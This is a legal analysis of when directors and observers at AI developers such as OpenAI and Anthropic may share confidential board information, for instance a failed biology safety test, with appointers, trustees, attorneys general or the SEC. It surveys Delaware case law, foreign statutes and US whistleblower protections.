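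The judge struck the passages from the complaint. Hughes Hubbard's *If You Have Someone Else's Stuff, You've Gotta Give It Back* (2024) reports that he did not address whether Teno was personally liable. Illumina thus stopped the funds from using the information in their lawsuit without having to prove that the leak had harmed it. Delaware's Supreme Court declined to hear an early appeal in April 2024 (Weinstein, Richter and de Wied, *The Limits on Sharing Confidential Information with Activists*).

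The line between nominating and designating a director is less clear than the opinion suggests. When an activist investor settles a dispute with a company, the settlement often lets the investor pick a candidate whom the board must recommend to stockholders. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thinks it is unclear whether this counts as a designation right, or whether the appointer's access to information continues after such a right lapses. The firm advises companies to resolve this in the agreement.

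It is also unclear how much a code of conduct would restrict a true nominee. Fioravanti used Illumina's code to reject Teno's claim that he thought he could share, but the funds had already failed on both recognised grounds. If the board adopts a policy against telling appointers anything, an investor who already has a contractual seat could argue that the company is taking back something it sold. An express limit in the original contract would be much harder to get round. Dearlove and Barrett recommend writing down at the start what information the appointer may receive and how it may use it, with a clause that lets the board stop the sharing if it is no longer in the company's interests.

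### England, Canada, New Zealand and Singapore

English law starts from the same duty but has no settled equivalent of the circle of confidentiality. The leading case on divided loyalty is *Scottish Co-operative Wholesale Society v Meyer*, which the House of Lords decided in 1958 on an appeal from Scotland. The society had set up a company with two experienced businessmen to make rayon cloth, and appointed three of its five directors. Once the society no longer needed the businessmen, it moved the trade into its own department and withheld supplies from the company. Its three nominees knew about this and did nothing. Lord Denning said they had put their duty to the society above their duty to the company. The Lords ordered the society to buy the businessmen's shares at a fair price.

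In *Hawkes v Cuddy* (2009), the Court of Appeal said that nomination does not by itself create any duty to the nominator. Directors may owe the nominator duties because they work for it or have a separate agreement with it, but those duties cannot reduce their duties to the company. They may take the nominator's interests into account, as long as they genuinely believe that their decisions are best for the company.

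Section 173 of the Companies Act 2006 also requires directors to exercise independent judgment. They do not breach this duty by following an agreement that the company itself has properly made, or by acting in a way its constitution authorises. Although the section does not deal with confidentiality, it means a nominee should not simply promise to report whatever the appointer asks for. English investors who want board information usually get the company's consent in the articles or the shareholders' agreement. A nominee who shares information without that consent takes a greater risk in England than in Delaware.

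In Canada, nominee directors by default may not share the company's confidential information with their appointer, according to the law firm Davies. Companies often allow it, but Davies advises getting the company's consent and setting the terms in advance. Even with consent, the nominee must act in the company's best interests, protect its legal privilege and obey the securities rules against tipping.

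Under section 145 of New Zealand's Companies Act 1993, a director may disclose company information to a person whose interests the director represents, unless the board forbids it. The company must record the recipient's name in its interests register. Section 158 of Singapore's Companies Act also allows such disclosure, but only if the director first tells the board what the information is and who will receive it, and gets the board's authorisation. The disclosure must also be unlikely to prejudice the company.

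In New Zealand, the director who lost the vote on the biology test could tell the appointer that evening, unless the board had already prohibited it. In Singapore, the director would have to ask permission from the five colleagues who had just voted against disclosure.

### Board observers

An observer generally owes the company no fiduciary duty, and so might seem freer than a director. The best-known authority is *Obasi Investment v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019), from the federal appeals court that covers Delaware. Investors in Tibet Pharmaceuticals sued two observers over misleading statements in the documents for its share offering. The observers could be liable under federal securities law if their functions were similar to a director's. The court held that their functions were not similar, because the observers could not vote, stockholders could not vote them out, and their loyalty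 was to the firm that had placed the shares.

*Obasi* was not about confidentiality, but if an observer's loyalty is to somebody else, a company can hardly rely on fiduciary duty to keep its information from that party and has to use a contract. A typical observer agreement requires secrecy and specifies whether the observer may report back. It also lets the company ask the observer to leave when lawyers give advice, because sharing that advice with someone who is not the lawyers' client can destroy the privilege. Trade-secret and insider-trading law apply to observers too.

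Microsoft held its observer seat at OpenAI for about eight months. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the two companies' relationship, and said that OpenAI's new board had made enough progress for it to step back. Microsoft sold its own AI products as well as investing in OpenAI, so news of a failed safety test could have helped it decide whether to offer the model to its customers, but could also have helped it compete. Whether the observer could report the test to colleagues would have depended on the agreement. *Icahn* and *Kalisman* would have given the observer little support, because they rest on a director's right to information, which an observer does not have.

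### Telling the OpenAI Foundation

A director of OpenAI Group, OpenAI's commercial company, has about as strong a claim as Delaware law offers to share information with their appointer, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints every Group director, so it has the right to designate. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group board, and the "one brain" reasoning applies to those directors too.

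The closest precedent is *In re CBS* (2018). Shari Redstone was a director of CBS and the key decision-maker at National Amusements, its controlling stockholder. CBS was in litigation with National Amusements and wanted to keep its legal advice from both Redstone and the company. The court thought it unrealistic to expect Redstone to separate what she learned at CBS from her thinking at National Amusements, so it let both see the advice given to the full board, but not advice given only to special committees. Similarly, if the Group had to negotiate with the Foundation over money, a committee of independent directors could probably keep its papers from the Foundation. It would be much harder to justify using a committee to hide a safety test from the Foundation, which is responsible for overseeing safety.

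*Kortum* suggests that a director who sits on both boards may sometimes have to speak. Suppose managers tell only two Group directors about the biology test, both directors also sit on the Foundation's board, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee is about to decide whether the model can go ahead. Unless their two roles conflicted, staying silent could breach their duties to the Foundation. This is the doctrine's most useful application at OpenAI, because the two boards overlap so much.

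### Telling Anthropic's trustees

Suppose Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elected the director in the biology example, and the director wants to tell the trustees, who may not already know, that the model failed its test and that the board voted five to two to keep quiet.

The trust can elect and remove its directors through a special class of stock, which fits the designation ground in *Icahn* well. The "one brain" reasoning does not apply, because none of the four people who were trustees in late October 2026 was also a director. The company could argue that the trust's directors are independent and so do not meet Laster's condition in *Kalisman* that everyone must understand the director to be the appointer's representative. But Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a majority of the board would ultimately be accountable to the trust as well as to stockholders, and directors would find it difficult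 to be accountable to people who were not allowed to know what the board was doing. No court has applied these cases to a trust with a public purpose, but the trustees are probably allowed to receive the news.

This reasoning covers only the directors the trust elects. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the founders will hold a majority of the vote for the other three seats once the share offering closes, so they are the more obvious appointer of any director elected to those seats from then on. The chief executive can brief the trustees on the company's behalf, but an outside director in one of those seats would need some other permission to share confidential information with them.

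Under an agreement with the company, the trustees themselves can also request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Lawyers who helped design the trust described the agreement in 2023 on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The company may withhold some information, for example to protect customers' confidentiality or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit, but neither reason would obviously cover a failed biology test.

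So the safest course may be for the director to suggest that the trustees ask for all recent tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic would then hand over the result under its own agreement, and the director would have disclosed very little. But the trustees can use this right only if they know what to ask for. Their right to advance notice is little help, since it covers events such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares, according to loops.

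Before relying on any of this, the director should check the current documents. The 2023 description dates from when Anthropic was a private company, and the cover of its 2026 prospectus describes the trust's voting power without mentioning information rights. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the company filed the trust agreement as an exhibit to the prospectus. But the lawyers described the information right as part of an agreement between the trustees and the company, so the director needs to see that agreement too, along with any code of conduct they have signed. If the code has an exception like Illumina's for the proper performance of a director's duties, the director could argue that it covers informing the trustees. That argument would be much stronger than Teno's, because the trust, unlike Icahn's funds, has a right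 to choose directors.

If the director does go to the trustees directly, it would be sensible to write to all of them, mark the message confidential and report only the result, the vote and the reasons the majority gave. The director should also expect the trustees' reply to create a conflict of duties. For example, if the trustees say they plan to replace two directors, and the board then considers a matter to which the plan is relevant, the director may have a duty to tell colleagues about the plan and a duty to the trustees to keep it secret. Dearlove and Barrett suggest that a nominee in this position should consider abstaining, though they doubt that abstaining is always enough.

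The trustees may not pass the information on. Fioravanti says in a footnote that an appointer who receives a company's confidential information is not free to spread it further. He quotes Laster and Zeberkiewicz, who compare the arrangement to a silo in which the director can share information, but which doesn't permit the director or the appointer to share it outside. Board information could also make the trustees insiders, who must not trade Anthropic's stock on the test result or tip off anyone who might. The company and large, long-standing groups of stockholders can go to court to enforce the trust, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article, so a trustee who gave the result to a newspaper could expect a lawsuit.

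Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, and a former trustee may join a rival, as Paul Christiano did when he became a director of the OpenAI Foundation. If trustees could take board information with them when they left, Anthropic's managers would have a good excuse to tell them as little as possible.

The trustees can still act on what they have heard. They can question the chief executive, ask for more information, and remove directors they have elected. The trust elects most of the board, so it could in principle install a majority that would vote to warn the government. But it could not make new directors promise to do so, since they would have to use their own judgment. The trust might also act too slowly to prevent harm from a dangerous model. It left one of its board seats empty for months in 2026.

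The trustees' one regular way to address the public is the commentary at the end of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year. They could use it to say that Anthropic should disclose more about its safety tests, as long as they did not reveal or hint at the result. To tell a regulator or the public about the test itself, both the trustees and the director who told them would need the board's consent or some other law that permits it, because Delaware's nominee cases permit disclosure only to the appointer.

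## Directors with a public mission

A director may have no appointer to tell, or may have one that already knows about the danger and does nothing. The director might then appeal to the organisation's purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit exists to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and it seems odd that loyalty to such a body could oblige a director to help it hide a danger to the public. The argument has four steps:

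1. A director owes loyalty to the organisation, and not to its managers or the other directors.
2. The organisation's purpose includes protecting the public.
3. Keeping the danger secret defeats that purpose.
4. So loyalty allows the director to disclose the danger, and perhaps requires it.

It is settled law that directors owe loyalty to the organisation, and some AI developers have public safety among their purposes. Whether secrecy defeats that purpose depends on the facts. The weakest part of the argument for disclosure is its conclusion that a director may therefore reveal the organisation's secrets, because a purpose sets directors' goals but doesn't authorise any one of them to disclose confidential information.

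### What a mission adds to a director's duties

Delaware holds a charity's directors to much the same standards as a company's. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the state's Supreme Court said that those who control a charitable corporation also have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. Similarly, under the California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation's directors owe duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries.

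Members of the public generally cannot sue to enforce these duties. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice says that OpenAI's are "all of humanity". California's attorney general also supervises charities that do business or hold assets there, even those incorporated in another state.

OpenAI Group has the same mission as the Foundation. As a public benefit corporation, it would normally have to balance that mission against stockholders' financial interests. But under the terms of both attorneys general, its directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. In the biology example, the chief executive argued that an early warning would frighten customers. OpenAI Group's directors could not properly consider the resulting threat to profits for its own sake. They might still argue that the company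 needs customers to fund its safety work, in which case they would be considering revenue indirectly.

Anthropic's directors have the ordinary balancing duty, which Delaware's statute makes hard to enforce. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, free of personal conflicts and one that some person of sound judgment would approve. Directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because they have an interest in the stated public benefit. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

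The threshold is much higher at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Not For Private Gain values the OpenAI Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, and Stokel-Walker reports that the stake is 26%, so 2% of OpenAI Group would be worth roughly $15 billion. At Anthropic, which is now listed, a director who owned $2 million of stock could sue as a stockholder.

The argument is much weaker at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which are ordinary companies. A director there could say that hiding a dangerous result will hurt the company in the long run, but the other directors are equally entitled to judge what is in the company's interests.

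### Whether silence defeats the mission

The five directors who voted to stay silent in the biology example could argue that they were protecting the public, since news of the result might encourage someone to steal the model or look for the same ability in another one. OpenAI's Charter, the statement of principles that the memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish, could support either side. It predicts that safety and security concerns will reduce what OpenAI publishes, but also that sharing safety research will become more important.

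A dissenting director therefore needs to explain what the recipient could do with the warning. A government agency might test other companies' models for the same weakness, or check whether the developer's security is good enough to stop a theft. If the agency could do nothing until the safeguards were finished, a few weeks of silence would hardly defeat the mission. The director has a stronger case for disclosure if the safeguards are repeatedly delayed, or if the company is meanwhile telling the government that its models are harmless.

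### Majority votes and judicial deference

Even if silence endangers the public, the decision whether to disclose belongs to the board, which acts by majority vote, and Delaware courts are reluctant to second-guess it. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors were properly informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Someone who challenges the decision must show something such as a conflict of interest, bad faith or gross negligence.

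OpenAI's rule on safety decisions might help a dissenter. If the minutes showed that the majority stayed silent to protect sales, those directors would have relied on something their charter forbids them to consider. But proving that the majority broke the rules would not give the minority the power to speak for the company. A director who claimed to speak only for themselves would avoid a false claim of authority, but would still reveal information that belongs to the company.

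Delaware's Supreme Court has considered how far a lone director may go in opposing the rest of the board. The chief executive of Troy Corporation had elected every director except Richard Schoon. Schoon believed that the chief executive dominated the other three directors and was blocking deals that would benefit stockholders, so he sued on the company's behalf.

In *Schoon v. Smith*, Ridgely (2008) held that Schoon, a director, had no right to sue on his company's behalf. Courts had originally let stockholders bring such suits to prevent a complete failure of justice, and the stockholder that elected Schoon could bring one itself. Schoon pointed out that directors are better placed to discover wrongdoing, and that New York lets them sue by statute. Ridgely replied that Delaware's legislature could pass a similar law but had not. He also wrote that being an independent director does not require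 someone to take boardroom disputes to court, and that the court had never recognised a duty to sue.

If loyalty does not require a director to sue, it probably doesn't require them to call a journalist either, since a judge can limit how much of the company's information becomes public in a lawsuit. *Schoon* was not about confidentiality, so it doesn't decide whether loyalty might *permit* a disclosure. But it suggests that Delaware courts will not readily create new powers for individual directors just because the existing ones are inconvenient.

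### The duty to act on warnings

Supporters of the mission argument may point to the duty of oversight, which comes from *In re Caremark* (1996). In that case, Chancellor Allen said that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that the company has a system for bringing important information to the board. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court made this duty part of the duty of loyalty. Directors breach it if they never set up such a system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore the information it provides.

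For years, stockholders almost never won these cases. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the case about Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream, made such cases look more winnable. According to the complaint, managers had received several reports of listeria, but the board had no regular process for hearing about them. The court thought that food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream, and that it was not enough that managers followed the regulations and told the board about operations in general.

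*In re Boeing* (2021) involved warnings that the directors could not have missed. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Stockholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the claims proceed. As evidence of bad faith, she cited, among other things, public statements that exaggerated how closely the board had monitored safety after the first crash. The directors' insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle the case.

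These cases give the director in the biology example good reasons to object to the vote. The director can ask for an investigation, an outside expert, a deadline for the safeguards and minutes that record the warning. A board that ignores the objection and these requests takes a real legal risk. But the cases are about what directors must do inside the company, and neither *Marchand* nor *Boeing* faulted directors for failing to contact a regulator or the press on their own. The claims also belonged to the company, so the settlement money in *Boeing* went to Boeing and not to the families of those who died.

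Directors' duty of oversight is strongest where the company may be breaking the law. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages, the Court of Chancery refused to hold directors liable for failing to foresee a business risk. The duty may therefore be weaker when a model gives dangerous biological advice in a closed test, since that may be legal.

The position changes if a law requires the company to report the result or to follow its own published safety rules. For example, Not For Private Gain explains that OpenAI risks penalties in California if it does not comply with its Frontier Governance Framework. Directors who knowingly let the company break such a law would probably breach their duty of loyalty. The obvious remedy is for the board to make the company comply. A director acting alone would still need authority from some other source to report the matter.

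### When directors speak to stockholders

Directors who do speak must be honest. In *Malone v. Brincat* (1998), stockholders of Mercury Finance alleged that its directors had knowingly approved false financial statements for years, and that the company had lost about $2 billion in value as a result. The directors had not asked stockholders to vote or sell their shares, which is when Delaware law usually imposes a duty of disclosure. The Delaware Supreme Court still held that directors breach their duties if they cause harm by knowingly giving stockholders false information about the company. It upheld the dismissal of the complaint but allowed the stockholders to amend it.

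*Malone* would matter if the company's annual report claimed that no model had ever helped a tester with a dangerous pathogen. A director who knew about the biology test should then refuse to sign the report and insist on a correction. But *Malone* does not require directors to volunteer bad news, and the company might correct the report by deleting the claim, which would keep the test secret.

Directors owe the duty in *Malone* to stockholders, not to the public. At OpenAI Group, the Foundation is a stockholder and elects the board, so lying to the Foundation would be particularly serious.

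### Going to court

California gives charity directors a power to sue that Delaware denied to Schoon. Section 5142 of its Corporations Code lets a director sue to stop or remedy a breach of charitable trust, meaning a failure to use a charity's assets for its charitable purpose. The charity, its officers and people with certain interests in the assets can also sue. The attorney general can sue too, or authorise someone else, called a relator, to bring the case.

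*Turner v. Victoria* (Guerrero, 2023) shows that a director who sues fellow directors can lose her seat. Debra Turner was one of five directors of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, named after her late partner. Prebys's son planned to challenge his disinheritance, and the other four directors supported a settlement that eventually came to $15 million, including taxes. Turner sued them in May 2017. That November, they nominated and re-elected one another but not her. The lower courts then dismissed her case because she was no longer a director.

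California's Supreme Court revived the lawsuit. Guerrero reasoned that defendants could otherwise end a lawsuit by voting out the director who brought it. She added that California had more than 110,000 registered charities, and that the attorney general had told the court he could not police them alone. But a director must still be in office when the case begins, so one who resigns before filing loses the right to sue as a director under section 5142.

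Section 5142 probably does not cover OpenAI's nonprofit, which is a Delaware corporation. Elon Musk, a co-founder and former director, relied partly on this section when he sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. In its request for judgment without a trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that the section applies only to nonprofits formed under California's nonprofit law, with a few exceptions that did not apply. It pointed out that the code deals with out-of-state corporations in a separate chapter that does not mention section 5142, and said that no court had applied the section to such a corporation. This reading served OpenAI's interests, but it fits the text well.

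The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) let Musk continue his suit under judge-made trust law rather than section 5142. It found that he could sue as a donor with a special interest in how OpenAI used his gifts. The order also discussed *Holt* (1964), in which California's Supreme Court let a minority of a charitable college's trustees sue the majority. A sitting director of the OpenAI Foundation would fit *Holt* better than Musk did.

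This route is still uncertain. An advisory jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. The ruling on standing therefore remains one trial judge's opinion. She had also dismissed the claims that Musk brought on the nonprofit's behalf, as OpenAI (2026) noted in a later filing. Another court might apply Delaware law and follow *Schoon*, because the law of the state of incorporation usually governs a corporation's internal affairs. The director could answer that a charity has no stockholders to sue in the director's place, but OpenAI would reply that the attorney general can sue.

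A director would also have to persuade the court that keeping quiet about a test is a breach of charitable trust. The best-known cases concern what a charity does with its assets. *Holt* is somewhat closer, because the trustees disputed whether a college of osteopathy could become a conventional medical school, but that change was far more fundamental than one decision to delay a warning.

If the case went ahead, the director would have a legitimate reason to give the court confidential facts. In *Holt*, the court said trustees were well placed "to bring the relevant facts to a court's attention". Court papers are normally public, so the director should ask to file the sensitive parts under seal.

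### OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 and agreed not to oppose it if OpenAI met certain conditions. California set out its conditions in a memorandum dated 27 October, and Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection the next day. Not For Private Gain compared the terms point by point and found them very similar.

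Under these terms, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees OpenAI's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. It can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a release, even if the model has met the company's own thresholds. OpenAI Group must also sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.

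People disagreed about how much this would matter. LAist reported that Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, thought the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, has since testified that the committee formally requested delays to two releases, which is some evidence against Weissman's view. But OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security matter, so outsiders cannot tell how far the right of approval extends.

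The committee could help a worried director more than a leak would. In the biology example, it could block the model's release until the safeguards were ready. It might also be able to order the company to warn the government, since a warning could count as a measure to reduce the risk. The memorandum does not list warnings among the committee's powers, so OpenAI could dispute this. If the committee did have this power, the disclosure would be authorised and the director would not have to breach any duty. But the director would first have to persuade the committee, and halting a release does not protect anyone if a thief copies the unreleased model.

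The attorneys general hear about some events in advance. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the Group's mission
- a charter amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint the Group's directors, or materially weakens its special stock
- a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California

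Delaware's terms include all of these except the move. California must also receive a copy of the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, and advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. A 21-day notice must include every material fact, and the attorney general can hire experts to examine it at the Foundation's expense.

None of these terms specifically requires OpenAI to report a failed safety test or a security incident. OpenAI must give California's attorney general timely information about its operations and its progress towards the mission, in connection with their regular meetings. That information might well include a test that revealed a serious danger, but the wording leaves OpenAI a lot of room to decide what to mention.

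No clause in the California memorandum permits or forbids an individual director to approach the attorney general. Neither the Delaware Department of Justice's summary of its conditions nor Not For Private Gain's comparison mentions such a clause in Delaware's statement. A director who wrote to either office would therefore have to rely on general law.

No court has decided whether the Foundation's directors may disclose safety concerns to an attorney general, but there is a respectable argument that they may. Delaware's nominee cases let some directors inform the stockholder they represent. The Foundation's directors owe duties to the public, and the attorney general is the public's legal representative, so telling that office is more like informing that stockholder than leaking to an outsider. Both attorneys general also made safety a condition of the restructuring. But the nominee cases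 depend on a right to choose the director, which the attorneys general do not have. An attorney general may also end up suing the charity, and OpenAI could argue that the memorandum already specifies who meets the office and how they set the agenda.

The director's position would be strongest if managers had misled California's attorney general during the review. The attorney general relied on OpenAI's statements being accurate and agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts. Concealing such a deception could put the restructuring at risk, so the director could plausibly say that reporting it served the organisation.

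A director with an ordinary safety concern should first ask the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee to raise it at its next meeting with the California attorney general's office, and get any refusal in writing. If that fails, the director's own lawyer could ask the office how it handles confidential information before the director reveals anything. The attorney general can also order people to give evidence about a charity under oath, which would compel a director to answer much as a subpoena does.

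Anthropic's directors have no similar agreement to rely on. Anthropic is a business, so an attorney general's power to supervise charities does not extend to its board. A director there who wanted to warn a public authority without the board's consent would probably need a statute that protects the report.

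## Directors under United States whistleblower law

American whistleblower law is a patchwork, and four questions help to sort it:

- Whom does the law cover?
- What may they report?
- Who may receive the report?
- Does the law offer protection from retaliation, immunity or a reward?

Anti-retaliation protection gives whistleblowers a remedy, such as reinstatement or damages, if their employer punishes them for reporting. They generally get it only after they have been punished and have proved their case to an agency or a court. Immunity stops a court from holding whistleblowers liable for revealing the information. A reward is a share of the money that a regulator collects because of the report. A law can offer any one of these without the others.

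Most of the statutes only protect against retaliation, and legislators designed that protection for employees who lose their jobs, so it suits outside directors badly. Reinstatement would force a director on stockholders, or on an appointer such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who are usually entitled to choose someone else. Back pay would replace only board fees, which may be a small part of the director's income. The director probably has more to fear from a lawsuit for breach of confidentiality, and employment remedies offer little protection against that. Immunity would help far more, but American law provides very little of it.

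### Sarbanes-Oxley and outside directors

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after an accounting scandal brought down the energy company Enron. Section 806 forbids a public company to punish an employee for reporting what the employee reasonably believes to be mail or wire fraud, bank fraud, securities fraud, or a violation of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules or any federal law against defrauding shareholders. The employee may report to a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, to Congress, or to a supervisor or anyone else at the company with authority to investigate. The list does not include journalists, and in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011) a federal appeals court refused to protect two auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a Seattle newspaper.

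Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act applies to companies that have registered securities under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 or must file reports under it, as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2012) explains. Anthropic therefore became subject to section 806 when it listed its shares. Privately held developers generally are not, although the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that the section also protects employees of a public company's private contractors.

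It is harder to say whether an outside director counts as an employee. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas gave the clearest answer in *Moody v. American National Insurance Company* (2020). Robert Moody, an independent insurance agent, was an advisory member of the company's board. He complained to the board and officers that the company was breaking securities law, and brought a related lawsuit on the company's behalf. He alleged that the company then removed him from the advisory role, cancelled its contracts with his agency and announced it would end the agency's office lease.

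Judge Jeffrey Brown dismissed the case. He said that holding a directorship does not make someone an employee, and called this "hornbook law", a rule basic enough to appear in textbooks. A director can also be an employee, but only through separate work with its own duties. Moody relied on a Labor Department regulation that defines an employee to include anyone "whose employment could be affected by" a company the law covers. Brown replied that the Supreme Court had not adopted a definition that broad in *Lawson*, and that a whistleblower must be an employee of whoever they sue.

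Other courts do not have to follow this ruling, and Brown did not need to decide whether section 806 covers elected directors, because Moody was not an elected director. But he wrote that he would not extend the section to board members "whether elected or advisory", and he cited an earlier North Carolina case that had made the same distinction. The director in the biology example should assume that section 806 offers no protection.

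Section 806 covers chief executives who sit on their own boards, because they are employees, but it protects them only when they report certain kinds of misconduct, such as fraud. Neal Verfuerth, the chief executive of Orion Energy Systems, complained to its board several times in 2012, including about overcharging by outside lawyers and possible patent infringement by the company. Orion fired him that November. According to the law firm Masuda Funai, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his whistleblower claims. A chief executive who told the board only that a model was dangerous would probably also be unprotected, because that is not a report of fraud.

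Directors can also be defendants in a section 806 case. The section forbids retaliation by a company's agents as well as by the company, and trial courts disagree about whether directors are agents. A California court decided in 2015 that they could be. The law firm Proskauer reports that a New York court later disagreed, partly because a single director has no power to act for the corporation. So if a board fires its head of safety for reporting fraud, the directors who voted for the firing may be personally liable. An outside director who reports the same fraud, however, would probably have no claim under the section.

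### Going to the SEC

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 seems more promising for directors. It defines a whistleblower as "any individual who provides" information about a violation of securities law to the SEC. A director is an individual, and the definition does not require a contract of employment.

The Supreme Court applied this definition literally in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president of a property company, told senior managers that he suspected securities violations, and the company fired him before he had reported anything to the SEC. The justices unanimously held that Dodd-Frank did not protect him from retaliation, because someone who reports only internally is not a whistleblower under that Act. If a director were removed after raising concerns only with the board, a Dodd-Frank retaliation claim would fail for the same reason.

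A director who goes to the SEC first is a whistleblower under the Dodd-Frank Act's definition but may still get no remedy for retaliation. The Act forbids an employer to discriminate against a whistleblower "in the terms and conditions of employment", and its remedies are reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs. An outside director is not employed by the company. The Act helps directors mainly through the rules that the SEC has made under it.

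The most important of these is Rule 21F-17. It forbids any action to "impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible securities violation, including enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to do so. The rule protects individuals and binds everyone, so it applies even if the whistleblower is not an employee or the company's shares are not publicly traded. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for making departing employees give up their right to whistleblower rewards.

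A company can break the rule without silencing anyone. In the first case under it, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without its lawyers' permission. The SEC knew of no one the warning had silenced. HomeStreet, a bank in Seattle, went further and tried to find out who had reported it. Someone suggested to one suspect that the bank might be able to refuse to pay their legal costs under an indemnification agreement. The SEC treated this as a violation too, in a 2017 settlement that also covered accounting problems. The case matters to directors because they depend heavily on indemnification and advancement.

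In July 2024, OpenAI employees used the rule in a complaint to the SEC. They alleged that the company made staff get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, 2025). The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that supports insiders at AI companies, says in *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* that nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC acted. OpenAI has since published a policy for employees that allows them to report to government agencies, but it may not apply to directors.

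Rule 21F-17 also expressly mentions directors. Professional rules usually stop a government lawyer from discussing a case with a company's directors without the consent of the company's lawyer. The second part of Rule 21F-17 allows SEC staff to talk directly, without that consent, to a director who has "initiated communication" with the agency about a possible violation. The company's general counsel cannot insist on being present.

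The rule does not expressly grant immunity, and enforcement is up to the SEC, so a director whom the company sues cannot rely on it as a complete defence. But the threat of SEC action should discourage most companies from suing, and courts may refuse to enforce a confidentiality promise on grounds of public policy. In *Erhart v. BofI* (2017), for example, a federal court in California let a bank's former internal auditor argue that his reports to regulators excused his taking of confidential documents. The rule also exempts some confidentiality agreements that concern legal representation, so in most cases directors still cannot disclose the company's legal advice.

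One federal law against retaliation does not depend on employment. Sarbanes-Oxley made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to harm "any person" in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence (18 U.S.C. 1513(e)). Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the law is narrow, since it does not cover reports to Congress or reports of lawful conduct. Prosecutors also decide whether to bring a case. Still, directors who plan to punish a colleague for talking to the FBI about fraud would be taking a serious risk.

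### Rewards for directors

The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects if their original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Directors can qualify, but Rule 21F-4 limits when they do, because the SEC did not want people whose job includes handling misconduct to collect a reward for reporting what others had brought them to fix.

The rule excludes information that a director has because another person told them of alleged misconduct, or because they learned it through the company's processes for identifying and dealing with possible violations of law. It clearly covers what an audit committee member learns by reading a complaint from the company's hotline. The exclusion might not cover a director who reads an ordinary safety report and notices that it contradicts what the company told investors, because nobody alleged misconduct to that director.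 But if the report came from the company's compliance system, the SEC could reasonably say that the exclusion applies.

There are three exceptions, and a director needs only one of them:

- The director reasonably believes that telling the SEC is necessary to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors.
- The director reasonably believes that the company is obstructing an investigation, for example by destroying records.
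- At least 120 days have passed since the director gave the information to the audit committee, the chief legal officer or the chief compliance officer. If the director received it in circumstances suggesting that one of them already knew, the 120 days run from that date instead.

In March 2015 the SEC used the 120-day exception to pay a former company officer about half a million dollars. The officer had learned of a fraud from another employee, and the people responsible for compliance had known for more than 120 days without dealing with it.

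The four-month wait in the exception affects only the reward. A director can report a suspected violation to the SEC on the day they discover it, and Rule 21F-17 applies from then on. If the danger is urgent, waiting to qualify for the reward would be hard to defend, and other directors would point to the delay as evidence of bad faith. A director can also report to the SEC without claiming a reward, which might make it easier to show later that the disclosure was not for personal gain.

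Rule 21F-4 also generally excludes privileged information, so a director would not normally earn a reward for reporting a memo from the company's lawyers about how to describe the biology test to investors.

### Immunity for trade secrets

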